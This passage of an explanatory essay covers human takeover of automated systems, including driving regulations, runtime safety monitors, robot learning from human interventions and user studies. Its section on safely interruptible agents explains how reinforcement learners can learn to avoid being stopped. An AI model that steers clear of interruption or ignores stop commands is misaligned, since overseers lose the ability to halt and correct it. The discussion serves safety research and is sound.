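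Checking the automation's decisions is harder still. A company installs a controller because it decides better or faster than the operator, and then asks the operator to check it. She cannot follow each decision as it happens, so she can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and that can mislead her. Some of BCOOLER's best decisions looked wasteful, and a controller can hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

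All this affects q, the term in the takeover rule for the user's own chance of failing. The termination model treats her skill as fixed, but if Bainbridge is right, q rises as the agent improves, because she gets less practice. Teaching her where the agent fails doesn't restore her skill at the controls, and neither does asking her to take over at the right time.

The paper is short and contains few measurements, so how persuasive it is depends on how well its premises fit a given job. They fit best when takeovers are rare and the process is fast. Bainbridge says that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice, so much of the argument applies to a highly reliable agent but not to one that needs help several times a shift. She calls it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automation may need the most investment in training people.

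What she recommends depends on how much time there is:

- If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically.
- If the process can be left for several minutes, an operator can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand.
- If a failure develops within seconds and without warning, a reliable automatic response is necessary, whatever it costs. Where none is possible and the cost of failure is unacceptable, nobody should build the process.
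- For failures that are somewhat slower, operators can buy time with responses that they have practised often on a realistic simulator.

She also suggests that operators might control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. So she wants to keep people able to take over, and does not think automatic shutdown is the right solution in every case.

### Who holds the view now

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have kept returning to the paper. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) uses case studies from three fields to look for ironies that persist. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a practitioner's essay, applies the argument to people who monitor AI agents doing office work.

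Many transport specialists agree about the problem. In a survey of more than 1,000 of them, which Reuters reported in July 2026, 30% named misunderstanding or misuse of driver assistance as the leading source of safety problems. Pratima Singh, who led the research, said the real risk was the interface between people and increasingly automated machines. But Ignacio Alvarez of Brembo, the brake maker that paid for the survey, wanted companies to explain to users what their systems can and cannot do. That remedy is closer to the view that users need teaching.

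Companies that run driverless taxis have built the view into their product. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, provides more than half a million trips a week and operates in 15 American cities, according to Walford (2026), in *No Mo’ Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving*. With no driver on board, the car's safety cannot depend on how quickly one responds. (Waymo's cars, like the other driving systems discussed below, are not known to use reinforcement learning.)

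### What a fallback changes

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has reached a situation in which it would fail half the time if it carried on. A user who takes over in time fails 5% of the time, and an automatic stop goes wrong 2% of the time. The chance of failure then depends on the arrangement and on how often she responds in time:

| Arrangement | She responds 90% of the time | She responds 50% of the time |
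| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent asks, and carries on if she doesn't respond | 9.5% | 27.5% |
| The agent asks, and stops if she doesn't respond | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| The agent stops without asking | 2% | 2% |

With the fallback, a slow user no longer makes the system much more dangerous. In this example, her slowness even makes it slightly safer, because the stop is more reliable than she is. The only reason to ask her to take over is that a stop interrupts the journey, so a prompt takeover becomes a matter of convenience. This result depends entirely on the 2% risk assigned to a stop, and the actual risk may be much higher.

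### The sequence in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 requires this design for automated lane keeping. These systems steer, brake and accelerate for long periods without the driver, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The regulation came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. The figures below come from *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the version that raised the top speed from 60 to 130 km/h. The Council of the EU listed the regulation among those that could be amended in June 2026, so some details may have changed.

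When the system needs the driver, it issues a transition demand, the regulation's name for a handover request. This might be because the car is approaching its exit, the lane markings have disappeared or a sensor has failed. If she does not respond, the sequence is:

| Time since the request | What the system does |
| --- | --- |
| 0 seconds | gives a visual signal with a sound or vibration, suspends films and other distractions on the car's displays, and keeps driving |
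| 4 seconds at the latest | escalates the warning, which must now include vibration or another signal she can feel |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, with a warning to the driver and hazard lights |
| during the manoeuvre | slows to a standstill, aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s² |
| after the car has stopped | switches itself off, and cannot be used again until the driver restarts the engine |

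The last step gives drivers a reason not to treat the stop as a convenient alternative to responding.

The request ends only when the driver takes control or the manoeuvre begins, so either the driver or the system is always driving. She can take control by steering, or by braking or accelerating while she holds the wheel. During a request, she can also take control just by taking hold of the wheel if the system confirms that she is attentive, for example because she is looking mainly at the road. This checks that she has accepted control, like the spoken exchange between pilots.

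The system also has to make sure in advance that she could respond. It looks for at least two signs from the last 30 seconds that she is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If it can't find them, it warns her, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request. It also issues one if she leaves her seat for more than a second or unfastens her seat belt.

For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before it gets there. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s². If it doesn't slow down while it waits, the request must come at least 524 metres before the exit. At 60 km/h, the distance is about 201 metres.

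Roadworks and fallen loads are detected with less warning. The system must prompt the driver to take over as soon as it detects one, but there may be less than ten seconds left. It must therefore still be able to stop for a blocked lane by itself, and must brake as hard as necessary if a collision is imminent. The design does not depend on ten seconds being enough for every driver.

The regulation leaves an important gap for severe failures of the system or the car. The manoeuvre may start immediately after such a failure, but the regulation allows for the possibility that the system can no longer meet its requirements. In that case, the system must aim to enable a safe transfer to the driver. These failures should be very rare, but in some of them safety could still depend on a prompt takeover by a driver who had no reason to expect one.

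### The rules approved in June 2026

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules are UN Regulation 185 and a parallel global technical regulation. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the two drafts relied more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring of cars in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

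A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough. Under the global technical regulation, it must show that the system can safely perform the entire driving task, according to a summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* says the rules also cover vehicles that can operate without a fallback user, a person expected to take over when the system asks. A manufacturer of such a vehicle can't cite a driver's takeover in its safety case and has to show that the vehicle can handle its own failures.

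When there is a user, the rules address where she is looking. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a set of amendments from May 2026 that refer to gaze directed at the area relevant to the driving task, which resembles the attentiveness check in Regulation 157. The same amendments specify "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in a table of the technical regulation and set the braking for it at 4 m/s², the limit that Regulation 157 uses for its minimum-risk manoeuvre.

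Approval of the UN's rules on automated driving is not evidence that the cars work. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* but called them the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

### A simple backup controller

A fallback also needs a trigger. In the simplest arrangement, a monitor switches to a backup controller when the system's state reaches a set limit. The backup can be much simpler than the agent because it only has to reach the fallback state. Trane's rule-based controller was the backup for BCOOLER, although it could also run the plant indefinitely.

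The limit has to be in a place from which the backup can still succeed. Take a car that is approaching a stationary queue, with a backup that brakes at 4 m/s² after a delay of half a second. At a speed of v metres per second, it needs a distance in metres of

d(v) = 0.5v + v²/8

At 30 m/s (108 km/h), this comes to 127.5 metres. If a monitor switched to the backup only when the queue was 50 metres away, braking at that rate could no longer prevent a collision.

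Even switching at 127.5 metres is slightly too late if the monitor checks the distance every tenth of a second, because the agent might accelerate between two checks. At 3 m/s², the car would travel three metres in that time and reach 30.3 m/s, and the backup would then need almost 130 metres to stop the car. The monitor must therefore switch when the queue is about 133 metres away.

The same reasoning works for other machines. Let R be the set of states from which the backup can reach the fallback state without an accident. The monitor lets the agent act only if every state that could result is also in R, and otherwise it switches to the backup. If the system starts in R, the backup always gets control in time, however bad the agent's policy is. This is a considerable advantage for agents trained by reinforcement learning, because nobody has to know where the policy fails.

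The guarantee holds only if the assumptions behind R are true. The monitor must measure distance and speed correctly, the road must have enough grip, and whatever went wrong with the agent must not have also disabled the brakes. The monitor will also interrupt some agents that were about to brake anyway, because it allows for the worst the agent could do. As in BCOOLER's trials, it can enforce only limits that someone has written down.

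### Teaching a robot to stop

One obvious fallback for a robot that is holding something is to keep still. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, tested whether a learned policy can do this in the middle of a task. Their robots were simulated and learned by imitation, not by reinforcement learning, and no person took control. They use "takeover" to mean a switch from the original policy to one that they had retrained.

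They first tested policies trained with other methods not to carry out a prohibited task, such as turning on a stove. Some of these policies left the stove off when they had control from the start. But when they took over shortly after the original policy had begun, they turned it on in nearly every run, and when they took over halfway through, they turned it on in every run. In another task, some policies dropped a bottle instead of placing it on a rack. A test that only checks whether the task was left unfinished would count that as a success.

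To teach the robot to hold still, Liu and colleagues took recorded demonstrations of the prohibited task and replaced every action with one that kept the arm in place and left the gripper as it was, open or closed. They trained the policy on these altered demonstrations together with unaltered ones of other tasks, so that it would keep its other skills.

They measured how far the held object had moved by the end of a run, and how often the gripper was still touching it:

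| What controls the robot after the switch | Movement of the held object | Gripper still touching it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original policy | 28.7 cm | 13% |
| Policy trained to return to its home position | 27.6 cm | 99% |
| Policy trained to hold still | 3.1 cm | 97% |
| Script that simply commands no movement | 1.3 cm | 99% |

The original policy moved the object 28.7 cm because it went on to finish the task, not because it was clumsy. Across a slightly wider set of tasks, it completed the prohibited task in 99.7% of runs. The policy trained to hold still completed it in 1.3% of runs and, by the study's criteria, never dropped anything or knocked anything over.

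Most of the few failures came in one task, which involved a bowl between a plate and a small dish. When the switch came halfway through, the retrained policy still put the bowl on the plate in 27.5% of runs, and in 37.5% when Liu and colleagues doubled the length of the runs, while the script never put it there. The script therefore looks like the better backup controller wherever it works. However, the retrained policy can also carry out permitted tasks with the same network, and it was nearly as successful at them as the original.

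The choice of training examples had a large effect. When Liu and colleagues taught the policy to hold still using only the part of each demonstration before the robot closed its gripper, it completed the prohibited task in at least 98% of runs after a switch. It had never been trained to stop while the robot was holding something. A learned fallback needs training in the states it will have to start from, which are often states that a safe agent would not reach.

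Liu and colleagues also included only tasks in which the script had already worked from the states they meant to test. This is a sensible check, and amounts to testing whether a state belongs to R. But it means the results don't cover situations in which holding still is the wrong response, for example because the object is unstable.

### When stopping is dangerous

Bainbridge gives an aircraft in flight as an example of a system that cannot simply shut down and must be stabilised instead. A car can stop, but not safely everywhere. Regulation 157 requires the system to choose the stopping place that reduces risk the most, which may be the hard shoulder. If the car can't get there, it stops in its own lane, where traffic may be approaching from behind at motorway speed.

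The takeover threshold, q + c/F, also applies to stopping the car if we replace q with r, the chance that the stop ends in an accident, and let c be the loss from an interrupted journey. In a lane of fast traffic, r may be high enough that a car with a minor fault should keep going to the next exit. A monitor that stopped the car at every small sign of trouble would then cause more accidents than it prevented.

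Defenders of fallbacks can reply that this is a reason to find safer ones. Regulation 157 does this by allowing speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during the manoeuvre. The car may slow down first, and normally has to wait at least three seconds after the manoeuvre begins before changing lanes, which gives other drivers some warning. If r is lower on the hard shoulder than in a traffic lane, a car that can reach the shoulder should also be readier to stop.

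To know whether such measures work, regulators need reports of stops that went badly. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that in April 2026 SAE, an engineering standards body, pointed out a weakness in the draft of the new UN rules. Manufacturers would have to report certain cases in which a vehicle failed to reach its low-risk condition, but not those in which it reached that condition in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other traffic on the way. If the final rules keep this weakness, the reports will make fallbacks look safer than they are.

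### Failures that never trigger the fallback

A car can't be relied on to stop for a danger it doesn't recognise. On 5 November 2026, three of Waymo's driverless cars entered an active construction closure on a motorway near Burlingame, California. The next day, another came upon highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco, and a widely shared video showed it trying to get past them. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from all California freeways, effective 11 November, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety", as Walford reports.

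Seven Waymo cars had already driven into freeway construction in the same area on 18 May, after six similar incidents in Phoenix in April. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May, recalled 3,871 driving systems in June, and resumed the rides in late July with updated software. According to the recall filing, the systems in the May incident either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave priority to avoiding other hazards. In the first case, a car would not begin a fallback, because its software would treat the road as open. In the second, the car had detected the zone but responded wrongly, and a monitor would have helped only if someone had given it a rule about cones.

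An attentive driver would probably have noticed the cones and braked. This is a serious objection to removing the user, since she can catch errors that the agent and its monitor both miss. Bainbridge would answer that the driver of a car this reliable is unlikely to be attentive. The incidents don't show how often human drivers, or people supervising an automated car, enter closed lanes, so they can't settle the disagreement. Waymo says the encounters on the motorway near Burlingame caused no injuries or collisions.

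A designer can accept both points by keeping the user's controls but not relying on her to use them quickly. Under Regulation 157, the driver can normally override the system at any time, so if she sees it miss a row of cones, she can still brake. A driverless taxi lacks this extra protection, so other people have to find and correct its mistakes, usually afterwards. Waymo's first attempt at a correction took from May to July and did not last. The freeway ban will stay in place until the company shows the department that its corrections work.

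## The view that takeovers should train the agent

Teaching the user, asking her for help and stopping safely can all limit the harm when an agent fails. None of them changes the agent, so it will fail in the same way next time. People who hold a fourth view want to use each takeover to correct the agent. The moment the user steps in shows where the agent does badly, and her actions show what it should do instead. If the agent learns from both, handovers should become rarer.

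Nobody has a list of the situations in which a learned policy fails, but recording takeovers gradually builds one, at least for failures that a user can spot in time. Most of the evidence comes from robots in training, where the user is usually a researcher or practised operator who watches for an hour or two, not someone who lives with a finished agent.

### From imitation to reinforcement learning

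The simplest way to teach a robot from human data is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy recorded demonstrations. But small errors take the robot into states that no demonstration covers, where it makes larger errors. A method called DAgger deals with this by asking an expert what she would do in the states the robot reaches. This is awkward for the expert, who may have to steer a car that isn't responding to her.

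*HG-DAgger* (2018) lets the human decide when to take over and gives her real control when she does. The agent acts until she judges that it is doing badly, then she takes over and corrects the problem. The software adds her actions to the training data, the agent trains on the enlarged set, and the cycle repeats. In simulated and real driving, this method needed less data than DAgger or behaviour cloning and made training more stable.

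HG-DAgger also uses the takeovers to set a threshold for risk. It measures how uncertain the policy is in each state and bases the threshold on the policy's uncertainty when people stepped in. Its designers hoped to use the threshold later to switch controllers automatically, much as an agent that asks for help does.

An agent that only imitates its teacher is unlikely to outperform them. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, therefore used takeovers as training data for reinforcement learning. Their system, HIL-SERL, trains real robot arms. The user watches and can replace the agent's command with her own at any step, using a 3D mouse. A separate network uses the camera images to give a reward only when the task is complete. Because later rewards count for less, the agent gains by finishing sooner, even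 if its teacher was slow.

HIL-SERL keeps two stores of experience. One starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations, and the other holds everything that happens during training. Steps from a takeover go into both, while the agent's own steps go only into the second. Each round of learning draws equally from the two stores, which gives the corrections extra weight. For example, if the demonstration store holds 3,000 steps and the general store holds 30,000, a corrective step is drawn 11 times as often as one of the agent's own.

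The results were very good. These are some of the tasks, compared with behaviour cloning on a similar amount of human data:

| Task | Training time | Success, behaviour cloning | Success, HIL-SERL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Pick up and plug in a USB cable | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
| Fit a part to a car dashboard | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Fit a timing belt over two pulleys | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |
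| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% |

HIL-SERL succeeded every time on all the other tasks too, and averaged 5.4 seconds per attempt, compared with 9.6 for behaviour cloning. However, the Jenga result is not evidence about takeovers. A person cannot correct a whip in mid-air, so that agent learned from 30 demonstrations and its own attempts.

The user takes over often at first and less as the success rate rises. This decline is partly deliberate. Luo and colleagues found that the policy improves faster when the person makes specific corrections and otherwise lets the robot explore, so they intervened less as training went on.

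Other researchers got less impressive results from HIL-SERL. In *UniIntervene*'s tests of it on five tasks, users had control for 34.3% of training steps, and the finished agents succeeded in 81% of attempts. A follow-up, *UniIntervene++*, reports that users had control for 54% of steps and agents succeeded in 83.7% of attempts on a slightly different set of tasks. Both papers present rivals to HIL-SERL, so the researchers may have had less reason to tune it, but the comparison suggests that a 100% success rate depends on the task and on who runs the training.

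### Learning from the moments when nobody steps in

HG-DAgger learns what to do only from the moments when the user has control. *MILE* also uses the rest, by modelling why she did or did not take over. In a state s, she intends some action a, and her mental model gives her an idea of which actions a′ the robot might take. The probability that she takes over is

P(takeover | s, a) = Φ(Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c)

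Here E averages over the actions she expects from the robot, and c is the takeover cost. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the expression in brackets is 0. This probit model makes the takeover rule probabilistic, so she usually steps in when the gain clearly exceeds c and seldom does when it falls well short.

*MILE* gives the example of a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter. With invented values and a takeover cost of 2, the model gives:

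| Situation | Her action's value minus the robot's expected value | Chance of a takeover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Glass jar, and she expects the robot to hit it | 5 | 99.9% |
| Plastic jar, and she expects the robot to hit it | 1 | 16% |
| Glass jar, and she expects the robot to steer clear | 0 | 2% |

The robot doesn't know these Q values, so *MILE* removes them. It assumes that the user is a slightly erratic expert who chooses each action with a probability π(a|s) proportional to e^Q. It follows that

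ln π(a|s) − ln π(a′|s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

If she would choose one action 20 times as often as another, for example, their values differ by about 3. The model then needs only her policy and her mental model of the robot, and a neural network learns each. Training adjusts both networks to predict when she took over, and also adjusts the policy network to predict what she did. The robot then adopts the learned policy, and the mental model is no longer needed.

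A moment without a takeover is also informative, because the formula gives it a probability too. Suppose the robot's expected action is equally likely to be as good as hers or worse by 4. With a takeover cost of 2, she would leave the robot alone 98% of the time in the first case and 2% in the second. If she does nothing, the chance that the action was good rises from 50% to 98%. With a takeover cost of 4, she would leave a bad action alone half the time, so the chance rises only to 67%. Her inaction is therefore stronger evidence of a good action when the takeover cost is lower.

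Some earlier methods also learned from the moments when the person did not take over, by training the robot to copy whatever it had done then, with various weights. *MILE* concludes more cautiously that the action the person expected from the robot was probably not much worse than the one they would have taken themselves.

In simulation, *MILE* did at least as well as five other methods on a moon-landing game and three robot-arm tasks, after 15 episodes with takeovers. On two of the arm tasks it also learned in rounds of one episode each, and within ten rounds it matched the expert that had corrected it. But the simulated users took over according to *MILE*'s own formula, so these tests show only that the method works if people behave as it assumes. *Q-OIL* found that real takeovers follow stalled progress rather than single bad actions, and argues that such simulated users lead to invalid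 conclusions.

The tests with people are therefore more important. In one, a real robot arm started with a policy that could not put an octagonal block through a matching hole. After four rounds of three episodes each, *MILE* reached a success rate of 80%, while the methods it was compared with improved little. Ten people then supervised the same task and were in control 30% to 40% of the time. *MILE* predicted their takeovers better than an ordinary neural network trained on earlier rounds, and better than a rule that always predicts no takeover, which would be right 60% to 70% of the time.

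*MILE* reports two limitations. It ignores how people judge events over time, for instance when they wait for a recoverable failure before stepping in. It also assumes the user's mental model of the robot is accurate. If she wrongly expects a good action, she does nothing, and the robot learns that its bad action was acceptable. This assumption is hard to satisfy in this kind of training because every update changes the robot she has learned to predict.

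### Credit for a rescue

When the user rescues the agent and the task succeeds, the learning algorithm has to assign credit for the reward to individual steps. Suppose a robot tilts a window at step 10, the user frees it, and the window is in place at step 60. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 at the end is worth 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.6, at step 10. A critic that learns from the outcome of the whole episode will therefore value the tilt at about 0.6, although the robot would have failed if left alone. The critic will value such mistakes more highly if the user rescues the robot more reliably.

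The error also works in reverse. If the episode fails despite her efforts, the same critic blames her corrections. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) avoids both errors by using the log of who had control:

| Part of the episode | Credit from the final outcome | Other use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent in control before the takeover | none | |
| User in control | none | the agent imitates her actions, and a critic learns from them what progress looks like |
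| Agent in control after the last handback | full | |

Such a critic could be called intervention-censored. In statistics, an observation is censored when it stops before the outcome is known, as when a patient leaves a medical trial early. Similarly, a takeover hides how the episode would have ended without the user. The method needs an accurate record of each change of control, because an error of a few steps would credit the agent with part of the user's work.

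HIL-SERL depends partly on how the operator takes over. Luo and colleagues warn against repeated long takeovers that end in success, because these make the agent's value estimates too high, especially early in training. Short corrections leave more of the task to the agent, so its success depends more on its own actions.

### Corrections that are not worth copying

This view assumes that the user's actions are better than the agent's. For a robot arm with a simple gripper, they usually are. *ROVE* (2026) studied a humanoid robot with dexterous hands, which is much harder to control. When a supervisor saw a failure coming, an operator in a motion-capture suit and headset matched her posture to the robot's as closely as she could and then took over.

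When they took over, even skilled operators hesitated, drew the hand back, or spent time getting used to the robot's position before they made progress. *ROVE* calls this the adaptation stage. HG-DAgger treats every human action as correct, so it learned the hesitation along with the recovery. On both tasks, erasing a whiteboard and putting bread into a toaster, it did worse than a policy trained only on the original demonstrations.

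*ROVE* changes both the rewards and the critic. It subtracts 1 point at each step and 500 at the end of the adaptation stage. The agent's actions before the takeover and the operator's fumbling after it therefore both lead to a large penalty, while the recovery that follows does not. This also keeps those earlier steps from getting credit for the rescue.

The critic then leans towards the better recoveries instead of averaging them all. Suppose that half the recoveries from some state earn −100 and the other half −300. An ordinary critic learns their average, −200. *ROVE* gives more weight to outcomes above the current estimate than to those below it. If the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the estimate v settles where the two pulls balance:

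0.9 × (−100 − v) = 0.1 × (v + 300)

which gives v = −120. Compared with this higher standard, the poor recoveries look clearly bad, and the agent learns to avoid copying them. Over three rounds of takeovers and retraining, success rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard and from 57% to 87% with the toaster.

An optimistic critic is useful for choosing what to copy, but it is probably a poor guide to when the agent needs help, because it estimates what a good recovery could achieve from a state. That may be far more than the agent can achieve alone.

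### Learning to avoid being stopped

An agent penalised for the events around a takeover can reduce the penalty by doing the task better or by avoiding situations in which people stop it. It can learn to avoid them even without a penalty, because it earns no reward for a task after it has been stopped.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch them from outside. Fetching is more important, so the robot gets a larger reward for it. But it rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in. The robot may learn to stay indoors and sort boxes, although nobody wanted to discourage it from going out.

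Whether this happens depends on how the agent learns. Sarsa, a classic algorithm, keeps the same kind of table as Q-learning, the method that trained the robot dog in the maze. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, Q-learning makes this update:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Sarsa makes a slightly different one:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

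The learning rate α sets how far each new experience moves the estimate. In Sarsa, a′ is the action that comes next. If a person stops the agent in s′, then a′ is the stop, and its low value lowers the value of the step that led there. Q-learning uses the maximum over all the actions available in s′, whether or not the agent got to take the best one, so the stop leaves the value of the earlier step unchanged.

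Orseau and Armstrong show the effect with a small example, in which γ is 0.5. In its first state, the agent can earn 0.9 and stay where it is, or earn 1 and move to a second state. It can go on earning 1 per step there, but with a probability of at least one half, a person forces it to take an action that earns nothing. Without interruptions, moving on is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2, and staying put is worth 0.9 times that, or 1.8. With interruptions, moving on is worth at most

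1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1.75

Sarsa therefore learns to stay in the first state, where nobody can interrupt it. Q-learning still values moving on at 2 and does so.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns to act as though nobody would interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property under certain conditions, and that Sarsa does too if its update is changed so that the next action, a′, is drawn from the agent's own policy rather than imposed by a person. HIL-SERL's critic also uses an action from the agent's own policy here, so a takeover does not automatically count against the step before it. However, the proofs cover agents that store values in tables, and HIL-SERL uses neural networks. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether policy-search methods, which include PPO, can be made safely interruptible.

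The proofs also require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, which it cannot do if the stop button always works. They therefore allow the agent to ignore some presses while it learns. Under one permitted schedule, it ignores a press at step t with probability k/log t, where k is at most 1. With k = 1, the agent ignores 14% of presses at step 1,000 and 7% at step one million. Few people would accept either rate on a machine that could injure someone. A smaller k lowers the rate but slows the learning.

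Safe interruptibility also conflicts with learning from takeovers. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward is correct, so they treat an interruption as a disturbance that the agent should disregard. But if the user steps in because the reward is wrong, an agent that disregards her will repeat the behavior as soon as it regains control. One compromise is to learn from what she does during a takeover but not from the fact that she stepped in, which is roughly what HIL-SERL does. *MILE* does learn from that fact, but uses it to infer what she wants rather than as a penalty.

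### Passing the takeovers to another agent

Constant supervision is tiring, and two recent systems let a second agent do most of it. *UniIntervene* continually estimates how close the robot is to finishing its task, as a value V from 0 to 1, and steps in when V has failed to rise for a while. Its risk score is the total shortfall of recent progress from an expected rate, multiplied by 1 − V. If the expected rate is 0.02 per step and the robot has been stuck at 0.3 for five steps, the score is 0.1 × 0.7, or 0.07, ignoring a discount for older steps. This is close to how people behaved in *Q-OIL*.

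*UniIntervene* then searches its memory of past takeovers for a similar situation and steers the robot towards a good state that followed it. On five tasks, users had control for 14.6% of training steps, compared with 34.3% with HIL-SERL alone, and final success was 88%, compared with 81%. With 100 test runs for each method, a difference of seven successes could easily be due to chance. In the follow-up study, the two methods tied at 83.7%.

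*UniIntervene++* keeps learning when to intervene while the robot trains. A scheduling agent chooses between the robot's own policy, a controller that guides the arm back to a demonstrated path, and a planner that works out movements from the estimated positions of objects. Each use of the controller or planner incurs a small penalty. The system also sets aside periods in which the policy works alone, and lengthens them when the policy does well. Without these periods, the scheduler might keep using a reliable controller or planner and never learn that the policy no longer needed it.

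Average success was 89.7%, six percentage points above the best alternative, and people had control for only 0.77% of training steps. They stepped in mainly early on, when the untrained policy got into unsafe states. But the robot's policy still needed help, nearly all of it from software, for 56% of the steps, about the same as the 54% for which people helped under HIL-SERL.

That software needs information about the task. When the researchers removed the planning program, success fell to zero on both tasks they tried. Automatic takeovers can also go wrong. After a rival system's gripper closed on nothing, the system guided the arm back to the demonstrated path and carried on as if it were holding the ring. A person would have had to step in to save the attempt.

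### Safer agent or less watchful user

A falling number of takeovers can mean that the agent needs fewer of them or that the user is missing more. Take 1,000 situations at the start of training and 1,000 later on, with invented figures and no needless takeovers:

| | Takeovers needed | Share she catches | Takeovers in the log | Failures she misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 100 | 90% | 90 | 10 |
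| Later, if the agent has improved | 20 | 90% | 18 | 2 |
| Later, if she has stopped watching | 100 | 18% | 18 | 82 |

The log shows 18 takeovers in both of the later cases, so we can't distinguish them by counting takeovers, but we can by testing the agent without the user. In one *UniIntervene++* task, the share of time the robot's policy was in control rose from 36% to 91%, while its success rate in separate tests rose from zero to 88%, so the agent had improved at that task. Such tests are easy when a failure means a dropped ring, but it would be too dangerous to remove the driver from a car on a public road to count how often it crashes.

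Neither *MILE* nor *UniIntervene++* measured how closely people were watching, and *MILE*'s formula has no term for attention. In the earlier example with a takeover cost of 2, the chance that the robot's action was good rose from 50% to 98% when she didn't take over. If she is looking away half the time, the correct figure is 66%, but the robot would still learn as though it were 98%. An inattentive user therefore does more harm here than under HG-DAgger, which would just get fewer corrections from her.

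As the agent improves, takeovers also provide less training data. If it fails once in 10,000 episodes, the user has only one chance to correct it in all those episodes, and she has to be watching at the time. If Bainbridge is right about fading skills, the user's corrections will also get worse, and more of them may be hesitant, like those in *ROVE*.

In the towel-folding task in *UniIntervene++*, people controlled the robot for 0.00% of the steps, but someone still had to be ready throughout in case it did something dangerous. This is the job that Bainbridge warned about. A trainer could occasionally introduce a fault to check that this person still reacts. If they don't, the robot needs a fallback that works without them.

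## Can users learn to predict an agent's failures?

Training an agent on takeovers works only if users take over at the right moments, so they have to predict its failures. Advocates of teaching users believe they can learn to do this in advance. Researchers have tested this by teaching people about an agent, usually in a video game or a driving simulator, and then asking them what it will do next or whether they would take over.

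### Wrong actions and missing ones

Huang and colleagues first tested critical states on Pong, the video game in which two players bat a ball back and forth. A state in Pong is critical when the ball has almost reached the agent's paddle. The researchers assembled the sets of states by hand, so that each set contained at most one kind of error, and divided 72 people among six conditions. One group saw only correct behaviour. A second saw a set with a wrong action, a third saw a set that was missing an important state, and two more each saw a different set that wrongly included a harmless state. The last group saw no states and learned only that the agent won 95% of the time.

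Everyone then looked at six game situations, two of them critical, and said for each whether they would take over. People who had seen a wrong action trusted the agent less, were less willing to deploy it, and chose to take over more often in two of the six situations.

A missing state had much less effect. It did not significantly lower people's trust, and they took over only somewhat more often, which could have been chance. This is a problem for the argument behind critical states, which relies on users to notice that a state is missing and take over when it arises. Huang and colleagues suggest that people gave the agent the benefit of the doubt because Pong is so simple. Users of a more complex agent may be more suspicious, but they will also have many more possible omissions to consider.

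Almost half of the people who had seen only correct behaviour would still have taken over in a critical state, even though they had just watched the agent handle a similar one. People who had only heard about the 95% tended to take over even more. These results may overstate how often people would interfere in practice. Huang and colleagues describe no penalty for taking over, so anyone who thought she was good at Pong had little reason not to.

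### Telling two driving agents apart

The main study used the two driving agents that crashed once in 700 steps and once in 640 steps. The better one had trained for more than three times as long. Their crash rates probably understate the difference in skill, because the agents could only steer and all other traffic was slower, which made many crashes unavoidable.

Sixty people each learned about both agents from ten critical states, randomly chosen states, or one minute of ordinary driving. They then looked at pictures of nine traffic situations, seven of them critical, and rated how likely they would be to take over in each.

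Only the people who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take over from the worse agent (p = 0.001, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 1,000 such studies). They also agreed more with the better agent's critical states than with the worse one's. However, their ratings of how much they trusted each agent did not differ significantly. A designer who asked only about trust might therefore have concluded that the critical states taught people nothing.

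The result shows that people could tell which agent was worse, but not that they knew where it was worse. The statistical test combined all seven critical situations, and the worse agent is known to have failed in only some of them. People who were slightly more wary of it in every situation would give the same result as people who had learned which situations it couldn't handle. General wariness is hard to justify for an agent that crashes only about 9% more often than the other.

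People who had seen critical states were also less inclined than the other participants to take over from either agent. That is an improvement if the others were too cautious, but seeing them also made people more relaxed about an agent that failed in simple traffic.

### A fault in the left lane

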